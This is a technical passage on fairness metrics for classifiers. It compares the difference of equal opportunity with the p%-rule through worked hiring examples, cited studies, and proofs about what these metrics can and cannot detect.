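One test used artificial training data with 1,000 qualified people in one group and 200 in the other, plus 1,000 unqualified people in each. A standard classifier tended to reject members of the group with few qualified examples. The proposed method produced similar true positive rates in both groups and kept good accuracy.

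DEO can also mean the difference in equalized odds, particularly in work on images, and researchers calculate that difference in different ways. In *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, it is the sum of the TPR gap and the FPR gap. *A Differentiable Distance Approximation for Fairer Image Classification* (Rosa, Drummond and Harandi, 2022) reports both the larger of the two gaps and their average. *FineFACE* (2024) uses DEO for equal opportunity and DEOdds for the sum.

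The choice of formula can change the result. With thresholds of 60 for group 1 and 50 for group 0, the employer's TPR gap is 0 and its FPR gap is 10 points. The DEO is 0 under Donini and colleagues' definition, 0.10 as a sum, and either 0.10 or 0.05 under the two versions that Rosa and colleagues use. Readers should check the formula before they compare DEO values from different papers.

### Gaps that arise under a single standard

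The main objection to the DEO is that two groups can have different TPRs even if the decision-maker holds everyone to the same standard. Suppose the employer knows each applicant's exact chance of being qualified, given everything it can observe, and selects everyone with a chance above 50%. In group 1, 500 applicants have a 90% chance and 500 have a 10% chance. In group 0, 250 have a 90% chance and 750 have a 10% chance. The base rates are therefore 50% and 30%, as before.

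The employer selects 500 people from group 1, of whom 450 are qualified, and 250 from group 0, of whom 225 are qualified. Group 1 has 500 qualified applicants in total and group 0 has 300, so the TPRs are 450/500 = 90% and 225/300 = 75%, and the DEO is 0.15. This gap exists even though any two applicants with the same chance of being qualified get the same decision. To close it, the employer could select another 450 people from group 0 who each have a 10% chance of being qualified, or reject about 83 of the people it selected from group 1, who each have a 90% chance.

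Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Whether an employer applies the same standard to both groups depends on how it treats the applicants it only just accepts or rejects. The TPR averages over all qualified people, most of whom may be far from that margin, so it also depends on how applicants' chances of being qualified are distributed within each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that this makes every metric computed from a confusion matrix, including the selection rate, a poor measure of fairness.

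Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, give a medical example based on survey data from 18,000 US patients. Screening for diabetes typically benefits patients whose risk is above 1.5%. If doctors screen everyone above that threshold, they miss 1.7% of White patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. Thresholds of 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would make both rates 0.7%, but doctors would then screen some White patients who don't need it and fail to screen some Asian patients who do. Removing even this small gap, a DEO of less than two percentage points, would therefore lead to worse decisions for some patients in both groups.

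Hardt and colleagues defend the condition because it shifts the harm of prediction errors from qualified applicants to the employer. Suppose group 0 also had 500 qualified applicants, but the employer's information about them was vaguer, so that 600 people had a 60% chance of being qualified and 400 had a 35% chance. Under a single standard, the employer would select only the 600, and the TPR would be 72%, compared with 90% in group 1. The other 140 qualified people in group 0 would lose out because the employer can't recognize them, and they can do nothing about it. Under equal opportunity, the employer would also have to select about 257 of the other 400, 167 of them unqualified. The employer would bear the loss from these selections and could reduce it by developing a better test.

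Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a gap in error rates is a bad guide to where a model predicts poorly. They used data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, where the positive label is a future violent crime and the favourable outcome is release. Their false positive rate is the share of defendants who would not commit a violent crime but whom a court would detain. It corresponds to the false negative rate in hiring. Their model predicted slightly better for Black defendants, ranking a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 76% of the time, compared with 75% for white defendants. The false positive rate was nevertheless much higher for Black defendants.

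They then deliberately made the predictions for Black defendants worse by giving low-risk and high-risk people the same average score. The false positive rates became equal when the ranking figure had dropped to 57%, barely better than guessing. An organization could thus satisfy the condition by discarding information, which is the opposite of what Hardt and colleagues intended to encourage.

Both arguments are correct about their own examples, and much depends on whether the organization could get better information at a reasonable cost. With perfect information, the gap disappears, whatever the base rates. If better information is available, pressure to close the gap can lead the organization to collect it. Otherwise, the organization can close the gap only by applying different standards to people with the same chance of being qualified.

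The DEO can't distinguish these situations. It is 0.15 in the example with different base rates and 0.18 in the example with vaguer information. Outside auditors rarely know the underlying chances. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), a paper on bias at LinkedIn, makes this point about hiring.

Hardt and colleagues proved a similar limit by constructing two cases with identical joint distributions of score, group and outcome. In one, the best score uses a stand-in for group membership, such as the language a person speaks at home. In the other, it uses only a direct cause of repayment, such as wealth. Most people would judge the two cases differently, but no test that relies on those three variables can tell them apart. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a violation as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of unfairness. A large DEO is a good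 reason to check whether an organization knows too little about one group, but it is weak evidence that the organization holds that group to a higher standard.

### Unqualified applicants

Because the DEO ignores the false positive rate, it can be 0 even when a classifier treats unqualified people in the two groups very differently. *Fairness in AI* (2024), a paper comparing fairness metrics with the law, has an example in which 10 of 20 male applicants and 6 of 10 female applicants are good matches for a job. If the employer hires five of the well-matched men, equal opportunity requires it to hire three of the well-matched women. The example leaves out the other ten men and four women. If the employer also hired all ten of those men and none of those women, the DEO would still be 0, even though 75% of the men and 30% of the women would be hired.

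In the credit study, equal opportunity made it easier for minority borrowers who would default to get loans than for white borrowers who would default. Hardt and colleagues accept this because the lender bears the cost and can improve its predictions. But Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that defaulting also harms the borrowers, who face fees and have more trouble getting credit later.

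## How a classifier can reach parity while ignoring the true labels

An employer can equalize its selection rates without learning anything about the applicants in one group, which is why Zhang and colleagues used two metrics. The p%-rule is calculated without the true labels, while the DEO compares predictions only for people whose true label is positive. Together they can reveal a classifier that moves toward demographic parity but neglects the labels. Zhang and colleagues made this argument in one sentence, without an example, but the employer's 2,000 applicants provide one.

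### Classifier B

Classifier A fails the four-fifths rule with a value of 68.9%. Suppose the employer wants to fix this without improving how it assesses people. In group 1, it selects the same 450 applicants as classifier A. In group 0, it draws 450 of the 1,000 names at random. Since 30% of group 0 is qualified, the draw will contain about 135 qualified and 315 unqualified people.

| Classifier B | Group 1 | Group 0 |
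|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 135 |
| Qualified and rejected | 100 | 165 |
| Unqualified and selected | 50 | 315 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 450 | 385 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 45% |
| TPR | 80% | 45% |
| FPR | 10% | 45% |
| Precision | 88.9% | 30% |

Classifier B has a perfect p%-rule value of 100%. Its DEO is 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35, compared with 0 for classifier A, and its accuracy is 68.5%, compared with 86%. It selects 140 more people from group 0 than classifier A does, but 105 fewer qualified people from that group. Its DEO would fall between about 0.30 and 0.40 in 95% of draws.

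An employer that wanted to harm group 0 could do more damage than random selection would. If it deliberately selected 450 unqualified people from group 0, the p%-rule value would still be 100%, but the DEO would be 0.80 and the accuracy 55%. Rivas and Frank prove that if half of each group is qualified, equal selection rates are compatible with any TPR gap from 0 to 100 percentage points, in either direction. At the extreme, a classifier selects exactly the qualified people in one group and exactly the unqualified people in the other, so both selection rates are 50%.

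### How large the DEO becomes

Under random selection, everyone in the group has the same chance, s, of being selected, so the TPR and the FPR both equal s. If the employer selects at random in group 0, then

DEO = |TPR₁ − s|.

At parity, s is also group 1's selection rate, which the selection-rate identity gives as π₁·TPR₁ + (1 − π₁)·FPR₁. Substituting this for s gives

DEO = (1 − π₁) × |TPR₁ − FPR₁|.

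The difference between the TPR and the FPR is 0 for random selection and 1 for a perfect classifier, so it measures how much better than chance the employer selects in group 1. For classifier B, it is 0.7, so the DEO is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. When the employer guesses in group 0, the DEO grows as its selection from group 1 improves. If it guessed in both groups, the DEO would be 0. Group 0's base rate does not appear in the formula, so the DEO would still be 0.35 if only 30 people in group 0 were qualified.

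The other factor, 1 − π₁, can make the DEO small even when the employer is guessing in group 0. If 90% of group 1 were qualified, the same TPR and FPR would produce a selection rate of 73% and a DEO of only 0.07. The DEO in this situation can't exceed 1 − s when the employer does better than chance in group 1, because a TPR can't exceed 100%. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019), a paper on how different disciplines understand fairness, describes a rule that draws a random number from 1 to 10 for each woman and rejects her if it is 9 or 10, so it accepts 80% of women. If a careful rule accepts 80% of men, the DEO is at most 0.20.

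The DEO is also small when the employer selects very few people. Suppose it hires 50 people from each group, choosing only qualified people from group 1 but choosing at random from group 0. About 15 of the 50 from group 0 will be qualified. The TPRs are then 50/500 = 10% for group 1 and about 15/300 = 5% for group 0, so the DEO is about 0.05, even though a qualified person in group 0 is half as likely to be hired as one in group 1. As with selection rates, reporting both TPRs next to the gap solves this problem.

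### Earlier objections to demographic parity

The objection predates the DEO. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues gave three examples in which a decision-maker satisfies demographic parity, which they call statistical parity, but treats individuals badly.

In a self-fulfilling prophecy, an organization selects unqualified members of a group to justify discriminating against the group later. Dwork and colleagues call this senseless but note that parity allows it. They add that a less malicious organization might select members of the group at random, as classifier B does, and accidentally build a bad track record for the group. They also mention firms that interview enough minority candidates to satisfy auditors but take less care to invite the best ones. They cite only a private communication for this, which is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

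This can also happen without any intent to harm. Suppose one group's culture steers its most talented students toward science and engineering, while the rest of the population steers theirs toward finance. An organization that looks for talent among economics students in both groups can reach parity and still miss the best people in the first group, because it applies the same rule to everyone regardless of group. The problem would show up in the DEO if the organization had a reliable label for talent.

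In the remaining example, a company shows an ad to members of one group who are likely to want the product and to members of the other group who are not. The two groups see the ad equally often, but clicking on it becomes a strong sign of group membership. The blog post *approaching fairness* (2016) gives a similar example, in which a luxury hotel chain offers a promotion to wealthy white people and to less affluent Black people who are unlikely to visit.

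Hardt and colleagues objected that parity lets a decision-maker accept qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as the percentages match. They also objected that parity rules out the perfect classifier when base rates differ. The employer must make at least 200 wrong decisions to reach parity, which lowers the accuracy to 90% or less. The DEO addresses both objections, since it is 0 for the perfect classifier and 0.35 for classifier B.

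The textbook chapter *Classification* describes a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The second group then appears to have performed worse. With classifier B, 89% of the people hired from group 1 would do well, compared with 30% of those hired from group 0. The base rates are 50% and 30%, but an employer that judged the groups by these hires would think group 1 was about three times as good, because it would be comparing carefully chosen people from group 1 with a random sample of group 0.

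Because of the selective-labels effect that Valdrighi and colleagues described, the employer would also calculate a DEO of 0 for classifier B from these records, which would hide the problem. The employer could still see the difference in precision but might blame the applicants for it.

The textbook compares the careless company with the "glass cliff", the tendency of struggling firms to appoint women and people of color as chief executives. If such a firm continues to do badly, it is likely to replace the chief executive with a white man. In both cases, people's poor records partly reflect the circumstances in which the firm chose them.

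These examples show that parity is not enough, not that it is worthless. Dwork and colleagues value it because no one can infer a selected person's group from the decision, even if other features, such as browsing history, reveal that group. The textbook notes that similar arguments apply to other statistical criteria. This is a reason to report the p%-rule and the DEO together rather than replace one with the other.

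Dwork and colleagues proposed a different remedy, treating similar people similarly. A regulator or another outside body would define a distance between any two people for the task at hand, and their chances of selection could differ by no more than that distance. Classifier B would violate this condition if a qualified applicant in group 0, with a 45% chance of selection, were very similar to one in group 1 whom the employer is certain to select. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that finding a suitable distance is one of the most challenging parts of their framework. Hardt and colleagues avoid this problem by using the true label instead. In effect, equal opportunity treats all qualified people as similar, which is much cruder but requires only data that many organizations already have.

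### How it happens without malice

An employer can end up close to classifier B without deciding to draw names. Hardt and colleagues say this can arise naturally when there is little or no training data for one group. The textbook's example is a company that has mostly hired from one group, and so understands that group better and has more data on it.

Suppose a model is trained on thousands of past hires from group 1 and very few from group 0. It learns which features predict good performance in group 1, but if different features matter in group 0, its scores for that group will barely distinguish qualified people from unqualified ones. In the worst case, it gives everyone in group 0 the same 30% chance of performing well. An employer that selects people with a chance above 50% would then select nobody from group 0. The p%-rule value would be 0% and the DEO 0.80, so both metrics would show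 the failure.

If the employer now requires equal selection rates, the model has to select 450 people from group 0, but it has no basis for choosing among them, so its choice is effectively random. The p%-rule value rises to 100%, and the DEO falls to 0.35. Qualified people in group 0 are better off, since 135 of them get a job instead of none. But the p%-rule no longer shows a problem, and an employer that relies on it has no reason to collect better data.

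In practice, the model would probably have some useful information about group 0. If the 450 people it selected included 180 qualified ones, the TPR would be 60% and the DEO 0.20. At parity, the general formula is

DEO = |(1 − π₁)(TPR₁ − FPR₁) − (1 − π₀)(TPR₀ − FPR₀)|.

The second term is zero when the selection in group 0 is random, and it grows as the model's information about the group improves.

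Scarce data does not always have this effect. As the textbook points out, if the two groups were alike in everything relevant to the prediction, more data on one would help the model predict equally well for both. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested how much scarcity matters by removing members of the disadvantaged group from the training data but not from the test data. Across eight combinations of data set and protected attribute, removing 80% of the group's training examples never changed the average TPR gap by more than three percentage points.

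Removing the group entirely had a clearer effect in a few cases. The gap between men and women rose from 8 to 21 points on the Adult income data and from 1 to 6 points on medical images of chest diseases. On Adult with marital status as the protected attribute, the gap between groups fell from 36 to 29 points. Incorrect labels for the disadvantaged group generally did much more damage than missing examples.

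These results weaken the claim that scarce data is a common cause of TPR gaps, at least on standard benchmarks. They don't show whether scarce data leads to the parity shortcut, because Ceccon and colleagues trained their models without any fairness constraint. The shortcut requires both poor information about a group and pressure to select more of its members.

### Reading the two metrics together

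The table gives an example for each combination of the two metrics, with the p%-rule value first and the DEO second.

| | Low DEO | High DEO |
|---|---|---|
| High p%-rule value | The groups have similar selection rates, and so do their qualified members. Example: selecting 450 people from each group, including 400 qualified people from group 1 and 240 from group 0 (100%, 0) | The classifier may be using the parity shortcut. Example: classifier B (100%, 0.35) |
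| Low p%-rule value | The gap probably comes from base rates or from how the classifier treats unqualified people. Example: classifier A (68.9%, 0) | Qualified people in one group are losing out. Example: the variant of classifier A that selects only 180 qualified people from group 0 (55.6%, 0.20) |

The usual threshold for a high p%-rule value is 80%. Whether a DEO is low depends on the selection rates, since a DEO of 0.05 is minor if the TPRs are 85% and 80% but serious if they are 10% and 5%.

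An employer can score well on both metrics without selecting equally well in both groups. In the table's example, 89% of the people selected from group 1 are qualified, compared with 53% of those from group 0. Drawing 450 names at random from each group would also score 100% on the p%-rule and 0 on the difference of equal opportunity.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to detect the combination of a high p%-rule value and a high DEO, but this combination does not prove that the classifier ignores the labels. Suppose the employer knows exactly who is qualified and has 400 places for each group. It selects 400 of the 500 qualified applicants from group 1, and all 300 qualified applicants plus 100 others from group 0. The p%-rule value is 100% and the DEO is 0.20, although the employer selected as carefully as it could in both groups. Here, the qualified people who lose out are in group 1, because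 that group has more qualified applicants for the same number of places.

Rivas and Frank found a similar reversal on the Adult data. They trained models to withstand small adversarial changes to their inputs and limited the gap between men's and women's average scores. Under attack, their logistic regression model had a TPR about 10 points higher for men with the loosest limit. With the tightest limit, the selection rates differed by only 0.25 points, but the TPR was about 20 points higher for women. The size of the DEO doesn't show this change of direction, so an auditor who finds a high DEO should check which group has the lower TPR. If it is the group whose selection rate the employer raised to reach parity, the shortcut is a more likely explanation.

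When the p%-rule value and the DEO are both low, the gap in positive prediction rates may come from different base rates, but the classifier may also be favouring unqualified people in one group. Only a comparison of the FPRs would reveal this. Even if the FPRs are equal, the recorded base rates may reflect past discrimination.

Bad scores on both metrics are the best reason to investigate, but they don't prove that the employer applied a stricter standard to one group. The employer that selected everyone with more than a 50% chance of being qualified applied the same standard to both groups, yet it had a DEO of 0.15 and a p%-rule value of only 50%. To find the cause, an auditor needs to know how the employer makes its decisions and how good its information is about each group.

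## What passing both metrics requires and what it still permits

To score 100% on the p%-rule and 0 on the DEO, a classifier needs the same selection rate and the same TPR in both groups. It can meet both conditions, but if the base rates differ and it does better than chance, it must select unqualified people at a higher rate in the group with the lower base rate.

### The joint constraint

Write t for the TPR that the two groups share. By the selection-rate identity, group 0's selection rate is π₀t + (1 − π₀)·FPR₀ and group 1's is π₁t + (1 − π₁)·FPR₁. Setting them equal and rearranging gives

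(1 − π₀)·FPR₀ − (1 − π₁)·FPR₁ = t(π₁ − π₀).

Each term on the left is the share of a group's applicants who are unqualified but selected. Group 1 has more qualified applicants, and the classifier selects the same fraction of qualified applicants from each group, so group 0 can match group 1's selection rate only if more of its unqualified applicants are selected. In the example, with 1,000 applicants per group, the employer must select 200t more unqualified people from group 0 than from group 1.

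Classifier C does exactly this. It makes the same decisions as classifier A, except that it selects another 140 unqualified people from group 0.

| Classifier C | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 240 |
| Qualified and rejected | 100 | 60 |
| Unqualified and selected | 50 | 210 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 450 | 490 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 45% |
| TPR | 80% | 80% |
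| FPR | 10% | 30% |
| Precision | 88.9% | 53.3% |

This classifier has a p%-rule value of 100% and a DEO of 0, but its accuracy is 79%, compared with 86% for classifier A. The gap of 160 unqualified people equals 200 × 0.8, as the constraint requires.

Another way to write the constraint is

FPR₀ = w·t + (1 − w)·FPR₁, where w = (π₁ − π₀)/(1 − π₀).

Group 0's FPR is thus a weighted average of the shared TPR and group 1's FPR. In the example, w is 2/7. As the gap in base rates grows, w grows and group 0's FPR moves closer to its TPR. Under random selection, the two would be equal. Subtracting both sides from t shows that the difference between the TPR and the FPR in group 0 is (1 − π₁)/(1 − π₀) times the difference in group 1, or 5/7 in the example. For classifier C, the difference is 0.5 in group 0 and 0.7 in group 1. Even an employer that knew exactly who was qualified in group 0 would have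 to select less accurately there to pass both metrics.

*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey, has an example with a much larger gap in base rates. Sixteen of 20 male applicants are qualified, but only two of 20 female applicants are. An employer with nine jobs satisfies equalized odds by hiring eight of the qualified men and one of the qualified women. The DEO is 0, but the p%-rule value is 12.5%. The problem, according to the survey, is that this preserves the gap, because people in well-paid jobs can afford a better education for their children. To pass both metrics with the same TPR of 50%, the employer would also have to hire seven of the 18 unqualified women. Only one of the eight women hired would then be qualified, compared with all eight men. Whether this would narrow the gap in the long run depends on factors such as how quickly people learn on the job, which neither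 metric measures.

With the base rates fixed, a classifier has four free quantities, the TPR and the FPR in each group. The two metrics remove two of them, so the employer can still choose t and FPR₁. Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *Maximal Fairness*, used this kind of counting to find which fairness criteria a classifier can satisfy together. They call a combination possible if the cells of the confusion matrices can still vary over a range, for a range of unequal base rates. All 21 pairs of the seven criteria they examined are possible, including demographic parity with equal opportunity.

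### The gap in track records

The precision in a group is the share of its applicants who are qualified and selected, divided by its selection rate. If both groups have a TPR of t and a selection rate of s, the precision is π₀t/s in group 0 and π₁t/s in group 1, so

precision₀ / precision₁ = π₀ / π₁.

The ratio of group 0's precision to group 1's doesn't depend on how well the employer chooses. For classifier C, it is 53.3/88.9 = 0.6, the same as 30/50. Group 0's precision can be at most 60%, and it reaches that only if everyone the employer selects from group 1 is qualified.

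Passing both metrics therefore doesn't prevent group 0 from building the bad track record that Dwork and colleagues warned about. Classifier C's records reproduce the ratio of the base rates exactly, so they are less misleading than classifier B's, which exaggerated the difference between the groups. But the gap between the groups is wider than under classifier A, whose precision was 77% in group 0, because the 140 extra people are all unqualified.

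Defrance and De Bie show that a classifier can combine demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal precision only if the base rates are equal or it selects no qualified people. When base rates differ, an employer that wanted equal selection rates and equal precision would have to give up equal opportunity. It could select 450 people, 240 of them qualified, from each group, but the TPRs would then be 48% in group 1 and 80% in group 0, a DEO of 0.32.

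### What the DEO adds when the employer knows who is qualified

The usual argument for adding the DEO is that a careless employer could reach parity by guessing. The DEO is also useful when the employer knows exactly who is qualified and has to select the same number of people from each group.

| Common selection rate | Qualified people rejected in group 1 | Unqualified people selected in group 0 | Wrong decisions | DEO |
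|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

If the employer selects both groups at the same rate, anywhere from 30% to 50%, 200 of the 2,000 decisions are wrong. Raising the rate within this range replaces rejections of qualified people in group 1 with an equal number of selections of unqualified people in group 0. The p%-rule value is 100% throughout, so all these rates tie on both accuracy and the p%-rule. Only the 50% rate also gives a DEO of 0, because the employer then rejects no qualified person in either group.

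The choice of selection rate matters when the two kinds of mistake have different costs. For the lender in Hardt and colleagues' credit study, a wrongly approved loan cost about 4.6 times as much as a wrongly refused one. At that ratio, selecting 30% of each group would cost 200 units and selecting 50% would cost 920. A profit-seeking lender under a parity rule would therefore turn away creditworthy people from the better-off group without approving any more people from the other group. Requiring a low DEO prevents this but costs the lender much more.

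At the customary threshold of 80%, the minimum number of wrong decisions falls to 100. The employer selects the 500 qualified people in group 1 and 400 people from group 0, 100 of them unqualified, which gives a DEO of 0. It could instead select only the 300 qualified people in group 0 and cut group 1 to 375, with 125 wrong decisions and a DEO of 0.25. Cutting group 1 takes more wrong decisions because each person cut reduces the number needed from group 0 by only 0.8. With the lender's costs, however, cutting group 1 would still be much cheaper, at 125 units against 460.

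Real employers don't know exactly who is qualified, so the accuracy lost by requiring parity depends on who is near the selection threshold. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derived the most accurate classifier for a given limit on the gap in selection rates or in TPRs. In both cases, the best rule estimates each person's chance of being qualified and applies a separate threshold in each group. They also prove that the lowest achievable error rate is a convex function of the permitted gap, so each further reduction of the same size in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

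For example, suppose the employer has rejected 100 people in group 0 who each have a 45% chance of being qualified and another 100 who each have a 20% chance. On average, selecting the first 100 would correct 45 errors and create 55, a net increase of 10. Selecting the second 100 would correct 20 and create 80, a net increase of 60.

This result also helps explain when the parity shortcut is likely. A classifier that minimizes errors under a parity limit selects the most promising people in each group, and it needs to choose at random only among people tied at the threshold. If it chooses at random across most of group 0, then either the developer didn't try to be accurate there or the model couldn't tell people apart. However, the theorem assumes the exact chances are known, and a model trained on limited data can do much worse than the classifier the theorem describes.

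### Passing both metrics without using the labels

The two metrics only compare the groups, so an employer that is equally careless with both passes. Classifier D selects 45% of each group at random. On average, it selects 45% of both the qualified and the unqualified people in each group, so its p%-rule value is 100% and its DEO is 0. In any single draw, the DEO would differ from 0 by about two points by chance. Its accuracy is 51%.

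Selecting everyone also passes both metrics, with an accuracy of 40%, the share of applicants who are qualified. When Hardt and colleagues introduced equalized odds, they acknowledged that any decision that ignores the applicant's features, score and group satisfies the condition, so the task is to find a good classifier that satisfies it.

An employer can also be careless with only some of its decisions. Suppose it starts with classifier A and closes the gap in selection rates by selecting 140 people at random from the 690 it rejected in group 0. About 12 of them will be qualified. Group 0's TPR rises from 80% to 84%, so the p%-rule value is 100% and the DEO is about 0.04. With 500 qualified people in one group and 300 in the other, the standard error of the TPR gap is about three points, so an auditor could not distinguish this DEO from 0. *Machine learning fairness notions* warns that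 an organization can game most group metrics by adding arbitrary people to "make up the numbers".

In general, if the employer starts with equal TPRs of t and tops up group 0 at random until the selection rates match, then

DEO = (1 − t)(s₁ − s₀)/(1 − s₀),

where s₀ and s₁ are the selection rates before the top-up. The formula shows that the DEO is small when t is high, because few qualified people remain among those the employer rejected. If classifier A had a TPR of 95% and the same selection rates, the DEO after the top-up would be 0.01.

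The employer could fill the 140 places more carefully by reinterviewing the people it rejected and selecting all 60 qualified people before adding 80 unqualified ones. This is the best possible top-up, but it has the worst DEO of the three. The table compares it with the other classifiers.

| Classifier | p%-rule value | DEO | Accuracy | TPR − FPR, group 1 | TPR − FPR, group 0 | Precision, group 0 |
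|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68.9% | 0 | 86% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 77.4% |
| A plus 140 unqualified people (C) | 100% | 0 | 79% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 53.3% |
| A plus 140 people at random | 100% | 0.04 | 80.2% | 0.70 | 0.56 | 56.0% |
| A plus 140 people, qualified first | 100% | 0.20 | 85% | 0.70 | 0.79 | 66.7% |
| B (random in group 0) | 100% | 0.35 | 68.5% | 0.70 | 0 | 30% |
| D (random in both groups) | 100% | 0 | 51% | 0 | 0 | 30% |
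| Everyone selected | 100% | 0 | 40% | 0 | 0 | 30% |

The DEO ranks the three ways of topping up classifier A in exactly the wrong order. The careful employer has a DEO of 0.20 because it finds every qualified person in group 0 but only 80% of those in group 1. It could lower this figure by finding the 100 qualified people it missed in group 1, which would be a real improvement, or by choosing less carefully in group 0.

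Passing both metrics gives only limited protection against a classifier that ignores the labels. If a classifier scores exactly 100% on the p%-rule and 0 on the difference of equal opportunity, the gap between its TPR and FPR in group 0 is a fixed positive multiple of the gap in group 1. One gap can't be zero unless the other is, so a classifier that does better than chance in one group can't be guessing in the other. This supports Zhang and colleagues in the case of classifier B, where the employer guesses throughout one group. But passing both metrics gives no protection against guessing in both groups, and little against guessing at the margin of one group.

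The remedy is to report the classifier's performance separately for each group. Zhang and colleagues reported a weighted macro F1 score, which combines precision and TPR and averages the result over the positive and negative labels. By my calculation, this score is 0.86 for classifier A and 0.51 for classifier D, so it would reveal the random selection. But an overall score can hide a drop in a small group's performance. If group 0 made up 5% of the applicants, the random top-up would lower its accuracy from 87% to about 75%, while overall accuracy would fall only from 85.1% to 84.5%.

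Even within a group, accuracy is less informative than the TPR and FPR because it depends heavily on the base rate. An employer that rejected everyone would be correct for 70% of group 0 and 50% of group 1. Each group's TPR, FPR and base rate are enough to compute every other rate in this example.

These figures are useful only if the groups are large enough. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) evaluated fairness constraints using the gap between the most and least favoured groups, with no minimum group size. Among groups with at least 30 test records, a parity constraint narrowed the gap in selection rates for all six models. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the gap fell from 38.5 to 18.7 points. The 30-record minimum excluded only eight of the 1,235 COMPAS test records, but a group of a few people can determine the largest gap.

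Good averages for each group can hide unfair treatment within a group. Suppose 60 of the 300 qualified people in group 0 are single women, and classifier C rejects all 60 and selects the other 240. Its TPR in group 0 is still 80%, and nothing in the table changes. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering. Checking every combination of attributes doesn't fully solve the problem, because the subgroups soon become too small to measure reliably.

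*Machine learning fairness notions* also gives an example with five women and five men in which the selection rate, TPR, FPR, precision and accuracy are the same for both sexes. The classifier rejects a qualified woman who has more education than any of the other women, and selects two unqualified women with less education and experience. Comparing the groups does not reveal a problem, but measuring performance would at least show that something is wrong, since accuracy is 40% and the FPR is higher than the TPR in both groups.

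### Why equal false positive rates can't be added

Classifier C's weakness is its FPR, which is 30% in group 0 and 10% in group 1. The obvious fix is to require equal FPRs as well, which would combine demographic parity with equalized odds. But if both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, only the base-rate part of Rivas and Frank's three-part split remains:

s₀ − s₁ = (π₀ − π₁)(TPR − FPR).

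The selection rates can be equal only if the base rates are equal or the TPR equals the FPR, and the second condition makes the decisions uninformative.

In Bargh and colleagues' hypothetical example, a bank can pass both metrics while choosing applicants no better than random selection would. At one setting, it preselects 30% of the applicants who would repay and 30% of those who would not, among both experienced and young workers. This satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds, so the bank scores 100% on the p%-rule and 0 on the DEO. But only 27.5% of the 2,400 people it preselects would repay, the same share as among all 8,000 applicants. Bargh and colleagues recommend that organizations check whether base rates differ before relying on comparisons of selection rates.

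In the hiring example, a classifier with equal selection rates and equal TPRs can be up to 90% accurate. Also requiring equal FPRs lowers the maximum to 60%, the accuracy of rejecting everyone.

Defrance and De Bie list demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal FPRs among the possible combinations of three criteria. Their equations show that a classifier that meets all three has a TPR equal to its FPR. The combination still meets their definition of a possible one, because that shared rate can be anything from 0 to 100%. They intended the definition to exclude combinations that leave a classifier too little freedom to be useful, but it doesn't exclude this one.

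*Classification* points out that the conflict is specific to labels with two values. Suppose an employer rates performance as excellent, adequate or poor. In group 1, the shares are 30%, 40% and 30%, and in group 0 they are 20%, 60% and 20%. If the employer selects 90% of the excellent applicants, 50% of the adequate ones and 10% of the poor ones in each group, it selects exactly half of both groups. The selection is informative, the groups' ratings differ, and people with the same rating have the same chance of selection in either group. The overall selection rates are equal only because the differences in ratings happen to cancel out.

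Small violations are enough to make a classifier informative again. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that, in each group,

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (ε + ρ)/|π₀ − π₁|,

where ε is the gap in selection rates and ρ is the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR. Classifier A, with ε = 0.14 and ρ = 0, lies exactly on this limit, since 0.14/0.2 = 0.7. If the employer allowed the two gaps to add up to only 0.05, the difference between its TPR and FPR could be at most 0.25. The limit is looser when base rates are closer. With the same allowance, it would be about 0.25 for men and women in the Adult data, where the base rates differ by 19.9 points, and 0.58 for white and non-white people in Californian census data on income, where they differ by 8.6.

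How far a constraint reduces its own gap varies a lot between data sets and models. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports results for a gradient boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, on data about students. An equalized-odds constraint reduced the model's equalized-odds gap by 64%, but a parity constraint reduced its parity gap by only 9%. With logistic regression on MEPS, a US survey of medical spending, the parity constraint reduced its gap by 81% and the equalized-odds constraint by 12%.

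### No finite checklist certifies fairness

The p%-rule and the DEO leave much open, and adding more criteria can't fully fix this. Smola and Smola prove that any finite list of criteria will still let something unfair pass. This differs from the conflict between parity and equalized odds, in which certain criteria can't hold together. The theorem concerns the unfairness that remains possible when every criterion on the list holds, and it applies even when the base rates are equal.

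The proof treats a fairness criterion as a comparison of averages. Demographic parity compares the two groups' averages when each person the classifier selects counts as 1 and everyone else counts as 0. Smola and Smola represent the whole difference between the groups' data as a vector, δ, in a space that can have infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction in that space. The gap a criterion measures is the dot product of its direction with δ.

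1. If the groups satisfy every criterion on the list, δ is perpendicular to all of their directions.
2. If the groups' data have different distributions, δ is not zero.
3. The direction of δ itself is then also a criterion. It is perpendicular to everything on the list, and the gap it measures is the full length of δ, so the groups violate it.

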